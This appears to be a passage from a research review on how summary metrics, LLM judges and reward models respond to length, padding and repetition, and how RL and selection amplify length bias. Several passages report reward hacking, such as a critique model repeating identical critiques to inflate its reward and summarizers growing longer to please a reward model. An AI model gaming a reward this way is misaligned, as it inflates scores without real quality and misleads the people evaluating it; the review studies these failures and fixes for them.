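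In *WIDAR*, Jain, Mavi and colleagues (2022) looked for signs of redundancy in existing ratings from *SummEval* (2020). Three experts had rated each of SummEval's 1,600 summaries of CNN/Daily Mail articles from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. *WIDAR* then changed ROUGE-L to weight the sentences of the reference summary differently. A *coverage weight* favors sentences that match more of the article, and a *redundancy weight* reduces the value of sentences that overlap with one another.

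The next table shows how well each version agreed with the experts, measured by Kendall's tau.

| Version of ROUGE-L | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weights | 0.102 | 0.087 | 0.062 | 0.204 |
| Coverage weight only | 0.105 | 0.075 | 0.064 | 0.201 |
| Redundancy weight only | 0.119 | 0.115 | 0.087 | 0.218 |
| Both weights | 0.129 | 0.108 | 0.083 | 0.239 |

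Removing the redundancy weight from the full version lowered agreement on coherence from 0.129 to 0.105 and on relevance from 0.239 to 0.201. Jain and colleagues conclude that people consider redundancy, directly or indirectly, when they rate these two qualities. They also point out that coherence and relevance ratings are more closely related (0.53) than any other pair (0.23 to 0.38), and suggest that non-redundancy is the common factor.

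The experiment doesn't support this conclusion well, because the redundancy weight measures repetition in the reference, not in the summary the experts rated. If a reference has four distinct sentences, all four get the same redundancy weight, and a system summary that makes one point four times gets no special penalty. If two of the four overlap, those two each get a weight of 0.75 and the others keep a weight of 1. The change may have helped simply by making ROUGE less dependent on flawed references.

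The pattern of gains also suggests that the redundancy weight did not capture the experts' dislike of repetition. Adding only this weight to the unweighted version improved agreement by 40% for fluency and 32% for consistency, but by only 17% for coherence and 7% for relevance. If the weight had captured that dislike, it should have helped least with fluency and consistency, which concern grammar and factual accuracy.

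The conclusion may still be right about coherence. Jain and colleagues say the sentences in a coherent summary should not be "completely unrelated or completely same", so coherence ratings are meant to take repetition into account.

### When raters notice repetition

Recent work on answers by language models suggests that people can recognize padding when asked to look for it. In *ConCISE*, Ghafari, Kol and colleagues (2025) took answers to questions about 50 Wikipedia pages and had GPT-4o rewrite each one to be notably longer, with filler and repetition but no new facts. Three people then rated the answers for conciseness from 1 to 5 and also compared pairs of answers, choosing the more concise one.

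The researchers tested a metric that measures how far a language model can shorten an answer without losing its meaning. Depending on the model, the metric picked the same answer as people in 90% to 94% of pairs. Its rank correlation with people's 1-to-5 ratings was lower, at 0.47 to 0.63. The two figures aren't directly comparable, but the gap would make sense if padding is easier to notice next to a shorter version.

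These results concern the conciseness of answers, not the overall quality of summaries. They also don't separate repetition from length. If each pair consisted of an original and its padded version, a simple word count would have agreed with people about as often. Ghafari and colleagues add that text that looks like padding can be necessary, such as regulatory disclosures in finance.

Sun and colleagues' raters gave short and long lead summaries almost the same verbosity ratings. Their task was harder because the longer summaries contained new sentences from the article, while the longer answers in ConCISE contained nothing new. People may be good at spotting text that adds nothing but poor at judging whether a new detail is worth including.

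Raters are most likely to miss repetition when the repeated statements use different words or are far apart. A rater may notice immediately if "police killed the gunman" appears twice in a row, but not connect it with "the siege ended in the attacker's death" eight sentences later. Someone who rates dozens of summaries in an hour has little reason to check for this kind of repetition.

Some rating methods don't penalize repetition, even if the rater notices it. When raters check a summary against a list of facts, each fact counts once, however often it appears. *QAPyramid* (2024), which breaks reference summaries into question-and-answer pairs and checks a summary for each one, adds a separate penalty based on the percentage of the summary that is repetition.

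### How repetition can hide the effect of length

If a system adds a sentence with new information from the article, the summary's informativeness rating should rise, as in Sun and colleagues' experiment. If the sentence only repeats an earlier one, raters who notice have no reason to raise the rating and may lower it. Those who miss the repetition may still reward the extra text, as RoSE's raters seemed to do when they saw only the summary.

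Under a word limit, a repeated sentence takes the place of another that may have contained a fact from the reference. A rater who checks facts against that reference would therefore tend to score the summary lower, even without noticing the repetition.

The two effects can cancel out when researchers compare systems. For example, one system might write 60-word summaries and two others 80-word summaries when none has a length limit. One of the 80-word systems uses its extra 20 words for new facts, which would add about 0.35 points at Sun and colleagues' rates. The other repeats itself, and raters take off 0.35 points. On average, the 80-word systems would score the same as the 60-word one, and length would seem not to matter. A weak correlation between length and ratings can therefore mean either that raters don't care about length or that the longer summaries in the sample were also more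 repetitive. To tell which, researchers need to measure each summary's repetition as well as its length, using a repetition measure that recognizes paraphrases.

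## How AI judges treat padded and repeated text

Few studies of human raters changed only a summary's length or repetition. That experiment is easy to run with AI judges. A researcher can lengthen a text without adding information, show a language model both versions, and record which one it picks. Results differ widely between models and even between prompts for the same model. Most of the tests used answers to questions, and the few that used summaries are harder to interpret.

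### Padding tests and truncation tests

In a *padding test*, the judge compares an original text with a longer version that has the same content. The judge should call a tie or slightly prefer the original. A judge that regularly picks the longer version seems to be rewarding length itself, which researchers call *verbosity bias*.

Longer texts often contain more information, so counting how often a judge picks the longer of two ordinary texts would not show whether it is biased toward length. A *truncation test* checks whether the judge picks the longer text when it is better. The researcher cuts a large part out of a complete text, and the judge should prefer the complete version.

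| Type of judge | Padding test | Truncation test |
|---|---|---|
| Values completeness but not padding | Ties or picks the shorter text | Picks the complete text |
| Prefers any longer text | Picks the longer text | Picks the complete text |
| Prefers any shorter text | Picks the shorter text | Picks the cut text |
| Can't tell the texts apart | Shows no preference | Guesses |

A judge that simply favors short texts can pass the padding test, and one that favors long texts can pass the truncation test, so both tests are needed to check whether a judge rewards completeness.

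### Padded answers to questions

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) ran both tests on Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and the May 14, 2025 version of Claude Sonnet 4. For the Gemini models and GPT-4o, Soumik used general names, which point to whichever version the company was offering at the time. The experiments date from April to June 2025, so newer models have since replaced all five.

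For the padding test, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote answers to 50 questions on maths, coding, creative writing, facts and following instructions. It then expanded each answer without adding new facts, which raised the average length from 64 to 178 words. The score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one. It runs from +1 (always longer) to −1 (always shorter). For the truncation test, Soumik cut 25 complete answers, averaging 485 words, to about 40% of their length.

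The table gives the padding score under three prompts. The first asked only for a verdict with reasons, the second required step-by-step analysis before the verdict, and the third added a scoring rubric to that analysis, with each pair judged in both orders. The truncation figures are for the first prompt.

| Judge | Padding: simple prompt | Padding: step by step | Padding: steps and rubric | Chose the complete answer |
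|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 | 0.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 | 1.00 |

If Llama never declared a tie, its +0.44 means it chose the longer answer 72% of the time. Claude's −0.12 means it chose the shorter answer in only six more pairs than the longer one, and GPT-4o's −0.04 means a difference of only two pairs. Unless the judges declared many ties, chance could easily produce scores as small as these two, so it isn't clear that Claude prefers shorter answers.

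The truncation results show that Claude and GPT-4o don't simply score shorter text higher. They are much less informative about Llama and the Gemini models, because a judge that always scored longer text higher would also pass this test. For these three judges, length alone could still explain the padding scores, though Soumik concludes from the truncation results that it can't.

The padding pairs are also flawed because in 16 of the 50, the "expanded" answer was shorter than the original. Soumik scored every pair by actual length, so a judge that chose the original in those 16 pairs counted as favoring length.

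A tie between a padded answer and a shorter one may not always be the right verdict, because a longer explanation of a maths problem can be easier to follow even if it contains no new facts. Soumik compared human and AI preferences for formatting. Two people preferred answers with headings and bullet points to plain prose 57% of the time, while four of the five AI judges did so 73% to 97% of the time. A similar comparison for padded answers would show how much of the judges' preference people share.

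The prompt mattered a great deal for some judges. GPT-4o went from neutral to +0.26 when it had to analyze the answers step by step. The rubric in the last version covered completeness and depth of reasoning, and a longer answer may look better on both. To find out whether a judge favors padding, researchers therefore need to test it with the prompt they plan to use.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, seem at first to contradict these results. They tested 21 judges, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on MT-Bench, a collection of chatbot answers that people have compared in pairs. For every judge, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011. The judges included all five of Soumik's models, and Llama 3.3 70B, which had the strongest preference for padded answers in Soumik's tests, had a correlation of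 only 0.001.

However, Norman and colleagues didn't pad anything. In ordinary pairs, the longer answer may be better or worse for other reasons, and those differences can hide a preference for length. The correlations are also small. With MT-Bench's 2,391 pairs, chance alone would typically shift a correlation by about 0.02, so we can't tell from them which judges are less biased. They give reason to doubt that length dominates the verdicts of recent models, but not evidence of how those models would treat a padded text.

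### Repeated sentences

Judges seem to handle exact repetition better than padding in new words. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) took ten good answers in each of four languages and added repeated sentences to the end. The judge, a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct compressed to run on a personal computer, compared each answer with its padded copy in both orders and at two levels of padding, giving 40 verdicts per language.

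| Language | Chose the padded answer | Verdicts out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| English | 7.5% | 3 |
| Arabic | 17.5% | 7 |
| Swahili | 17.5% | 7 |
| Hindi | 25.0% | 10 |

A judge that guessed without declaring ties would choose the padded answer half the time, so this judge did much better than guessing, even in Hindi. The English and Hindi results differ by seven verdicts, but ten answers per language are too few to establish a real difference. The padding was also light, since both levels add only one sentence by KC's formula.

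This small model rarely chose the padded answers, while the much larger Llama 3.3 70B often did. The tests differ too much to compare directly, but the type of padding may explain the gap. An exact copy is easy to spot next to the original, but an elaboration in new words can look like a better explanation.

Repetition may be harder to catch when the judge scores one text at a time. *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (2024) reports an older test in which researchers told GPT-3.5 to consider redundant information when rating fluency. Added repetition still barely lowered its fluency scores, although most of the grammatical errors they introduced lowered its grammar scores by more than 2 points. Human annotators given the same instruction also overlooked the repetition.

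Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, set a harder test, in which a separate model padded the worse of two answers with relevant but redundant sentences. They took the pairs from RewardBench, a collection in which one answer is known to be better, and used only questions with verifiable answers. The judge was Qwen3-4B, which can either answer directly or reason first. The table shows its *consistency*, apparently the percentage of verdicts that stayed the same after the padding.

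| Type of question | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult chat questions | 59.45 | 71.89 |
| Reasoning problems | 88.28 | 95.06 |
| Average | 73.86 | 83.48 |

On the chat questions, padding lowered the judge's consistency far more than adding an irrelevant sentence did. With an irrelevant sentence, such as one about an assistant's volunteer work at an animal shelter, consistency without reasoning was 84.10. But without reasoning, the judge was right on only about 60% of the difficult chat questions before padding, so some of the verdicts that changed when the worse answer was padded may have been corrections.

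Reasoning made this judge more consistent, but step-by-step analysis made GPT-4o more favorable to padding. This may be because the two studies used different kinds of answers. Jayarao and colleagues padded an answer that was worse, so a judge that worked through the problem could find the fault. Soumik's paired answers had much the same content, so there was usually no fault to find, and the longer answer gave the judge more to praise.

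### Padding and completeness in summaries

Results from chat answers don't carry over fully to summaries. Exact repetition is a fault in both, so results on repetition should transfer best. Elaboration may help someone who has asked a question, but it defeats the purpose of a summary. A judge told that it is rating a summary might therefore penalize padding more than it would in a chat answer. But the judge is often given the source article, which will support every padded sentence, so it may treat the padding as careful coverage.

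Cachola and colleagues tested padding on human-written summaries of scientific papers, using 50 from each of four collections. They had Llama 3.3 70B rewrite the summaries to be longer without adding information, or shorter without losing any. Llama and Prometheus-7B, a smaller model built for evaluation, then scored the results on qualities such as relevance, coherence and informativeness.

The researchers calculated the rank correlation between the degree of rewriting and the average score. If length alone doesn't affect a score, the correlation should be close to 0. For most of the judges' scores, its absolute value was 1.0, the maximum.

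That result may be less serious than it sounds. A rank correlation of 1 means the average score moved in the same direction at every step, but the changes could be tiny. The absolute value also doesn't show whether longer versions scored higher or lower. Llama also judged rewrites it had written itself, which may not have preserved the original content exactly.

In another test, the researchers added up to five irrelevant sentences from other documents. Llama's coherence score fell reliably, with a correlation of −0.58, but its relevance score did not. Prometheus's relevance and fluency scores fell reliably, but its coherence score did not. A researcher who used only one of these scores could miss irrelevant padding.

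ROUGE-1 fell consistently in this test, but the unpadded text seems to have been the reference summary itself, so it started with a perfect score that any added words would lower.

As its equivalent of a truncation test, the study built each summary up one sentence at a time. Llama's scores tended to rise as the summary became more complete, with correlations between 0.42 and 0.58, but at most 13% of the added sentences raised the score. Prometheus failed the test on every quality. Soumik's judges did much better, but they saw the complete and cut answers side by side, and the cut answers were missing more than half of the text.

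Another result suggests a problem with the test. ROUGE scores reportedly fell as sentences were added. If the full summary is the reference, this shouldn't happen, because each added sentence increases the matches without introducing errors. The drop could have come from averaging summaries with different numbers of sentences, since the short ones drop out of the later steps. This averaging could also affect the judges' correlations.

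### Overlap with human-written summaries

Judges may also favor machine-written summaries for reasons other than length. In *Blind to the Human Touch*, nine models with roughly 1 to 12 billion parameters chose between a human-written summary and a generated one. The researchers measured how similar the two summaries were by averaging four word-overlap scores, ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and two versions of BLEU. Each judge saw the pair in both orders, and its choice counted only if it stayed the same.

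The judges rarely chose the human summary, however much it overlapped with the generated one. All but the smallest model chose the generated summary more often as the overlap fell. Mistral 7B, for example, chose the generated summary less than a quarter of the time once the average overlap passed 0.5. As overlap rose, more of the judges' choices changed with the order of the summaries. The larger models tended to pick the second summary, and the smaller ones the first.

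The study can't show how length affects these choices, because the researchers tried to keep length constant. They restricted the length of the human summaries and asked the models for around 100 words, so a large difference in length probably doesn't explain the preference for generated text. But if the generated summaries that ran long also overlapped less with the human ones, a preference for length could explain part of the pattern.

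The results at high overlap have a simpler explanation. Summaries written from the article never scored above 0.55 for overlap, so the researchers got higher scores by having models rephrase the human summaries while keeping many of their long phrases. The judge was then comparing two versions of nearly the same text, so its choice could easily depend on the order in which they appeared.

Newer and larger judges gave the opposite result on other collections. Liu and colleagues, who compared human summaries with those of five recent models, also used those models as judges, leaving out each model's verdicts on its own summaries. The judges ranked the human summaries above each model's in 70% to 95% of comparisons, slightly more often than the human raters had. For both the judges and the raters, differences in content seem to have outweighed any preference for longer text.

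The judges' conciseness scores are less reassuring, because several models matched or slightly beat the human writers despite condensing the source less. Like the human raters in that study, the judges didn't seem to base these scores on length.

The two studies differ in more than the size of the judges. *Blind to the Human Touch* used CNN/Daily Mail and summaries of how-to articles, and its judges only had to pick the best summary. Liu and colleagues had references better suited to the task, and their judges scored each quality separately. Any of these differences could have helped the human summaries.

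### Padding and repetition in reward models

A *reward model* is trained to predict which output people would prefer. Its faults matter more than an ordinary judge's because developers use its scores to train other models. "Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback" (2020) tested two reward models, with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters, on Reddit posts. The table shows how often each model preferred the unpadded text.

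| Unpadded text | Padded text | 1.3B model | 6.7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The post's title | The title repeated twice | 84.6% | 58.4% |
| Human-written summary | The same summary plus "What should I do?" | 34.3% | 74.5% |

The larger model was much worse at rejecting the repeated title, so a bigger model isn't necessarily a better judge of repetition. One possible reason is that titles are shorter than the summaries these models learned from, so repeating one brings it closer to a normal length. The smaller model was worse at rejecting the added question. That question was out of place because the test used a forum where people share embarrassing stories and don't usually ask for advice.

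The same team also tested the reward models on summaries that its labelers had edited to improve them. When an edit made the summary longer, the models scored it above the original 86.8% and 89.2% of the time, about as often as people preferred it. When an edit made the summary shorter, they scored it higher only 63.6% and 66.0% of the time, at least 10 percentage points less often than people preferred it. The models thus undervalued good cuts, which is a more realistic fault than overrating repeated titles.

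More recent reward models can err in the other direction. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five of them on school maths problems, each with a correct answer, a padded version of that answer and an incorrect answer. Padding raised the average length of the correct answers from 171 to 477 words, while the incorrect ones averaged 184. A model that ignored length would choose the correct answer over the incorrect one equally often with or without padding.

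An older model based on DeBERTa often chose the correct answer when it was padded, but did no better than chance when it was concise. Several newer models were less likely to choose the correct answer when it was padded. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues suggest that such efforts can overcorrect. In summarization, a model with the same fault would rank a short, inaccurate summary above a longer, accurate one.

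## Training and selecting systems on length-sensitive scores

A score that slightly favors long summaries does limited harm if researchers only report it. If they use it to select or train a system, the summaries get longer, and even a small bias can have a large effect.

### How selection magnifies a small preference

The simplest way to optimize a score is *best-of-N selection*. A model writes N summaries of the same article, a program scores them, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one. The summaries vary in length, so if length raises the score even slightly, the developer tends to keep one of the longer ones.

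Suppose the correlation between length and score is 0.2 across a model's summaries of an article. If lengths and scores follow a normal distribution, the longer of two summaries has the higher score 56% of the time. Labelers in the 2020 study of preference training chose the longer of two Reddit summaries about as often.

| Summaries to choose from (N) | Average length of the winner |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0 |
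| 2 | 61.7 |
| 8 | 64.3 |
| 64 | 67.0 |
| 2,048 | 70.3 |

Selection alone has a limited effect because it can only return a summary the model would sometimes have written anyway. Training removes this limit by changing the model. In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes several summaries, each receives a score called a *reward*, and the training program makes high-scoring summaries more likely. Because longer summaries tend to score higher, the next batch is longer on average, and its longest summaries again tend to score highest. If each round raised the average length as much as best-of-8 selection does, ten rounds would raise it from 60 words to 103. Real training is less regular because the spread of lengths and the correlation between length and score both change.

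How long the summaries become depends on the score used to train or select the system. F1 eventually penalizes added length, but recall doesn't. A reward model's scores may keep rising as summaries grow well beyond the lengths in its training data, where nobody has checked the scores against human judgments.

### Optimizing word overlap

Paulus, Xiong and Socher used ROUGE as a reward in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (2017) and noted that optimizing it didn't consistently improve the summaries. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues confirmed this with best-of-N selection in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). They had a model with 1.3 billion parameters write up to 2,048 summaries of each Reddit post, then selected the one that scored highest on ROUGE or on one of three reward models. Labelers compared the selected summaries with the human-written references.

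As N grew, the summaries picked by ROUGE stopped improving sooner than those picked by the reward models, at a much lower level of quality, and then got worse faster. ROUGE did worse even though it had the advantage of comparing each candidate with the reference, while the reward models scored candidates without one.

Length probably explains only part of this. In pairs of summaries from the same model, the longer one had the higher ROUGE score 58.6% of the time. By the arithmetic above, the highest-scoring of 2,048 summaries would be about 0.9 standard deviations longer than average, which is not much for Reddit summaries of a few dozen tokens. A bigger problem is that ROUGE was a weak guide to quality at any length. It matched labelers' choices on about 57% of pairs from models trained to imitate human summaries, and on about 50% of pairs from a model trained on preferences, which is no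 better than chance.

*Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (Böhm, Gao and colleagues, 2019) explains why a metric that ranks systems well can still be a poor reward. Training depends on differences between summaries of the same article, and among such summaries the rank correlation between ROUGE-1 and human ratings was only 0.29. The researchers called a summary good if it had a high average rating and was among the best two of five for its article. By that standard, more than 60% of the summaries that ROUGE-1 identified as good were not. A reward model they trained on 2,500 human ratings reached a correlation of about 0.5.

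Next, five people rated summaries of 30 CNN/Daily Mail articles from 1 to 3. All three systems extracted sentences from the article.

| System | Reward in training | ROUGE-1 | Average tokens | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExtAbsRL | ROUGE | 41.5 | 94.5 | 1.66 |
| Refresh | ROUGE | 40.0 | 83.4 | 2.27 |
| NeuralTD | Learned from ratings | 39.6 | 85.6 | 2.52 |

People ranked the systems in the exact reverse of ROUGE's order. Böhm and colleagues attribute ExtAbsRL's high ROUGE score to its longer summaries, citing Sun and colleagues' curves. Those curves account for only part of ExtAbsRL's 1.9-point lead over NeuralTD. Even at the rate TextRank gained between 50 and 71 words, nine extra words would add about 0.8 points.

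The researchers also blame ExtAbsRL's low ratings partly on repetition. Four of its 30 summaries contained redundant sentences, and those four had an average rating of 1.2. Without them, the system's average would rise only to about 1.73, so most of the gap must have another cause.

A second experiment gives better evidence about the reward itself. Böhm and colleagues trained the sentence-picking part of ExtAbsRL twice, once with ROUGE-L and once with their learned reward. A separate component rewrote the chosen sentences. They cut off the second version's summaries at 1.2 times the reference's length, because the original's summaries were about that long. With length roughly equal, the learned reward lowered ROUGE-1 from 40.9 to 39.2 but raised the human rating from 1.75 to 2.20. The number of summaries with redundant sentences fell from six to two. The ratings covered only 20 articles and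 came from three raters, but the difference between the versions was statistically significant.

A program can even build text that is unfit to read and still scores well. Ordinary training can also produce cruder tricks than the ones in these experiments, especially when the reward resembles recall. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) trained a model to write critiques of other models' answers and rewarded it for covering the points in human critiques. With recall as the reward, the model wrote far too many critiques. A reward based on F1 worked better at first, but after long training the model began repeating identical critiques, and its reward rose while its verdicts got worse. The language model that counted the matches seems to have credited each copy. ROUGE's clipped counts would have prevented this. The researchers then told the counting model to check for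 repetition first.

*AffectGPT-RL* (2026) describes a similar failure in a system that names the emotions in a video. Its metric ignored synonyms, so listing more emotion words carried no penalty and improved the chance of a match. The researchers multiplied the reward by a penalty for listing more words than the correct answer contained.

### Optimizing human preferences

Stiennon and colleagues trained their main models on human preferences in three steps. Labelers chose between pairs of summaries, a reward model learned to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning then adjusted the summarizer to raise the reward model's score. The full reward also included a penalty for drifting away from the original summarizer:

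reward = reward model's score − β × log(probability under the trained model / probability under the original model)

This penalizes text that the original model would rarely have produced, but it doesn't target length specifically. The team also limited summaries to 48 tokens and kept only posts whose human-written summaries had 24 to 48 tokens. Labelers tended to choose longer summaries within that range, and the trained models came to write summaries near the top of it.

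The reward model slightly exaggerated the labelers' preference for longer summaries in some cases. When comparing summaries by the 6.7-billion-parameter model before preference training, it scored the longer one higher 60.3% of the time, while labelers preferred the longer one 56.9% of the time. For summaries by the smaller model, the two rates were almost the same. Preference training also made the large model's summaries of news articles 38% longer, even though the summarizers had not trained on news articles.

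The team estimated that length explained about a third of the large model's lead over the version without preference training. After an adjustment for length, labelers still preferred the model's summaries to the references about 65% of the time. The token limit may have reduced the effect of length, because it left the summaries little room to grow.

Other projects let their models write longer outputs. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three sets of preferences, all for answers or conversation rather than summaries. To separate the effect of length from other improvements, they sorted outputs into groups 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after training within each group. If a model had gained only by writing more, its rewards within a group wouldn't rise.

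They also trained models on a reward based only on how close the output came to a target length. Language models simulating human annotators then compared each trained model's outputs with the starting model's.

| Preferences | Tokens before and after | Reward gain not due to length | Wins, learned reward | Wins, length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (general questions) | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
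| Stack (technical questions) | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD (conversation) | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The 2% figure is less certain than it looks, because few WebGPT answers from before and after training had similar lengths. In a run with a stronger penalty for drifting, which allowed a better comparison, the share was 15%, so length still accounted for most of the gain.

The length-only result is harder to interpret. The simulated annotators may favor long answers, but Singhal and colleagues also had them judge the longest of eight answers from the starting model. On WebGPT, these longest answers averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of comparisons, while answers from the model trained for length averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. Training for length must therefore have changed something besides length. The researchers suggest that the drift penalty discouraged empty repetition, so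 the model had to reach the target length by writing more descriptive answers.

In the WebGPT data, people chose the longer answer only 55.7% of the time. But among answers to the same question, the reward model's score had a correlation of 0.72 with length. If both are normally distributed, as assumed earlier, such a model would score the longer answer higher in about 76% of pairs. Singhal and colleagues traced this stronger length bias to the way their reward models learned little from most examples and relied on a small set of easy ones, in which the longer answer was usually preferred.

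Balancing the preferences, so that longer and shorter answers won equally often, had mixed results. On Stack, it cut the trained model's answers to 148 tokens, shorter than before training, and they won 57% of comparisons with the standard version's. On RLCD, the reward model's scores still correlated with length at 0.62. On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely above chance.

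### A length penalty for summaries

*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) adjusts the summarizer directly, without a reward model, by raising the probability of the preferred summary relative to that of the rejected one. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), Park, Rafailov and colleagues applied DPO to Stiennon and colleagues' Reddit data, where preferred summaries averaged 37.9 tokens and rejected ones 35.2. The model learned from this difference of less than three tokens to write summaries about twice as long.

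The growth in output length came from how the models' reward behaved on text unlike the training data. A model trained with DPO has an implicit reward, which depends on how much training raised the probability of a given text. On the summaries and dialogue answers in the original data, this reward had little or no relationship with length. On the trained models' own outputs, length explained 30% to 46% of the reward's variation. Checking a reward against existing summaries may therefore miss its dependence on length.

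Park and colleagues began their correction by subtracting a fixed amount, α, from the reward for every token. Working through the DPO equations then gives a small change to the training objective:

margin = β × (change in log-probability of the preferred summary − change in log-probability of the rejected one)

loss = −log σ(margin + α × (preferred length − rejected length))

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and ordinary DPO sets α to zero. The extra term makes the model learn more from pairs in which people preferred the shorter summary. With α at 0.05, a difference of ten tokens adds or subtracts 0.5 inside σ. At the start of training, when the margin is zero, such a pair gets a weight of 0.62 if people preferred the shorter summary and 0.38 if they preferred the longer one, compared with 0.50 in ordinary DPO.

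With this setting, summaries of Reddit posts grew only slightly longer than they were before preference training. GPT-4 judged quality by comparing the models' summaries with the ones people had preferred. Adding the penalty lowered the models' win rate slightly, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

Developers can also limit length by raising β, which keeps the model closer to its starting point. At the same average length, the new penalty raised the win rate by nearly 15% over that approach. Equal length matters here because GPT-4 tends to favor longer text. But the experiment used one model with 2.8 billion parameters, and no people rated its output.

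### Excess length in recent models

*Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) tests whether newer models still write more than necessary. Its benchmark, YapBench, has 304 prompts that need only a short response. Some are unclear inputs, such as "help", which call for a brief question in return. Others ask for a single fact or one line of code. The researchers wrote the shortest sufficient answer to each prompt and counted how many characters longer a model's answer was. A model's overall score is the average of its median excess in each of these three categories.

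| Model | Unclear input | Fact | Code | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18 | 36 | 14 | 23 |
| GLM-4.7 | 139 | 59 | 2 | 66 |
| GPT-5.2 | 190 | 50 | 21 | 87 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 218 | 51 | 23 | 97 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 335 | 87 | 257 | 226 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 235 | 303 | 741 | 426 |
| GLM-4.5 | 1,200 | 986 | 2,096 | 1,427 |

When asked for the largest planet in the solar system, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered "Jupiter", while Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 added its diameter and several other facts. GPT-3.5 Turbo had the lowest overall score of all 76 models, although it dates from 2023. Borisov and colleagues report that excess length rises slightly with release date, but the correlation across 57 models is 0.21, which could easily be due to chance. GLM-4.7 wrote far less than its predecessor GLM-4.5, so developers can evidently change this behavior.

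The benchmark doesn't show that preference training causes the excess, since GPT-3.5 Turbo had such training too. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and their developers have since released stronger ones.

YapBench contains no summarization tasks, and its prompts don't state a length limit. The closest evidence for summaries is Liu and colleagues' comparison, in which five recent models, given no word limit, condensed their sources less than human writers did. These studies don't test whether the newest models write overlong summaries when asked for short ones.

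### Newer ways to separate length from quality

Subtracting a length penalty from the reward, as Park and colleagues did, can lead a model trained with reinforcement learning to raise its score just by writing very little. Suppose a good summary has a reward of 0.8 and average length, and a useless fragment has a reward of 0.2 and a tenth of that length. If the penalty is 0.8 times the length relative to the average, the good summary scores 0 and the fragment scores 0.12. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, found that subtracting a penalty lowered performance at every strength they tried. DPO may avoid this problem because it learns from fixed pairs of existing texts and doesn't reward fragments the model produces during training.

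Their method, GR³, scales the reward instead:

new reward = reward / (1 + α × length / average length)

With α at 0.8, the good summary now gets 0.44 and the fragment 0.19. Being short adds little to the score of a poor summary, although in this example an α above 5 would still put the fragment ahead. On a set of competition maths problems, GR³ reduced output by 32% compared with ordinary training and raised the score from 41 to 44. Much of that output was reasoning, which a model may be able to cut more safely than the content of a summary.

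Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, identified a weakness in GR³ when quality is scored by degree rather than as pass or fail. This kind of reinforcement learning makes a response more likely if its reward is above the average for the same prompt, and less likely if it is below. Adjusting rewards for length also changes the average, so a response that was slightly above average can fall below it. When the researchers applied GR³ to stored batches of responses, 11.73% of the responses crossed the average. When they converted the same rewards to pass or fail, only 0.30% did.

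Their own method, QGLAS, first identifies the above-average responses by quality alone. It then gives a bonus to the shorter ones in that group and leaves everything else unchanged. The bonus is larger when the above-average responses are close in quality.

The table shows results for two models on instruction following, difficult chat prompts and creative writing. GRLC is another method that adjusts the reward for length.

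| Training | Qwen3-4B: tokens | Qwen3-4B: quality | GLM-4.7-Flash: tokens | GLM-4.7-Flash: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,792 | 20.5 | 6,571 | 43.0 |
| Quality only | 4,207 | 32.0 | 7,199 | 60.3 |
| GR³ | 2,824 | 29.2 | 4,780 | 55.1 |
| GRLC | 2,877 | 29.1 | 4,935 | 54.8 |
| QGLAS | 2,845 | 32.3 | 4,904 | 60.0 |

QGLAS cut length by about 32% compared with training on quality alone and kept 98% to 102% of the improvement, while the other two methods kept 68% to 76%. GPT-4.1 judged the chat and writing tests, and any preference it had for longer answers would have worked against QGLAS. But the token counts include the models' hidden reasoning, so they don't show how much shorter the visible answers became.

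Developers can also change the reward model. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) presents a design whose scores correlate less with length and whose accuracy on a difficult test set is 2.0 to 2.7 percentage points higher. A lower correlation on existing answers is only a partial safeguard, given what Park and colleagues found when their models wrote new ones.

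*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) addresses that problem by inferring a reward from texts by human experts and updating it during training. The model exploited a fixed reward by writing longer and longer outputs. Refitting the reward as the model changed suppressed this behavior, and the resulting model won 84.2% of comparisons with the fixed-reward version. Because the aim was to match the experts, the reward could still favor longer text where they wrote more. For summaries, the outcome would depend on who wrote the examples, since people summarize the same article at very different lengths.

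## Correcting scores for length

Developers can discourage padding by penalizing length during training, but researchers comparing finished systems have to either make them write to the same length or adjust the scores afterwards. A *length-controlled score* estimates what a score would have been if the compared texts were equally long. Each method relies on an assumption about how much credit extra words deserve, so different methods can rank the same systems differently.

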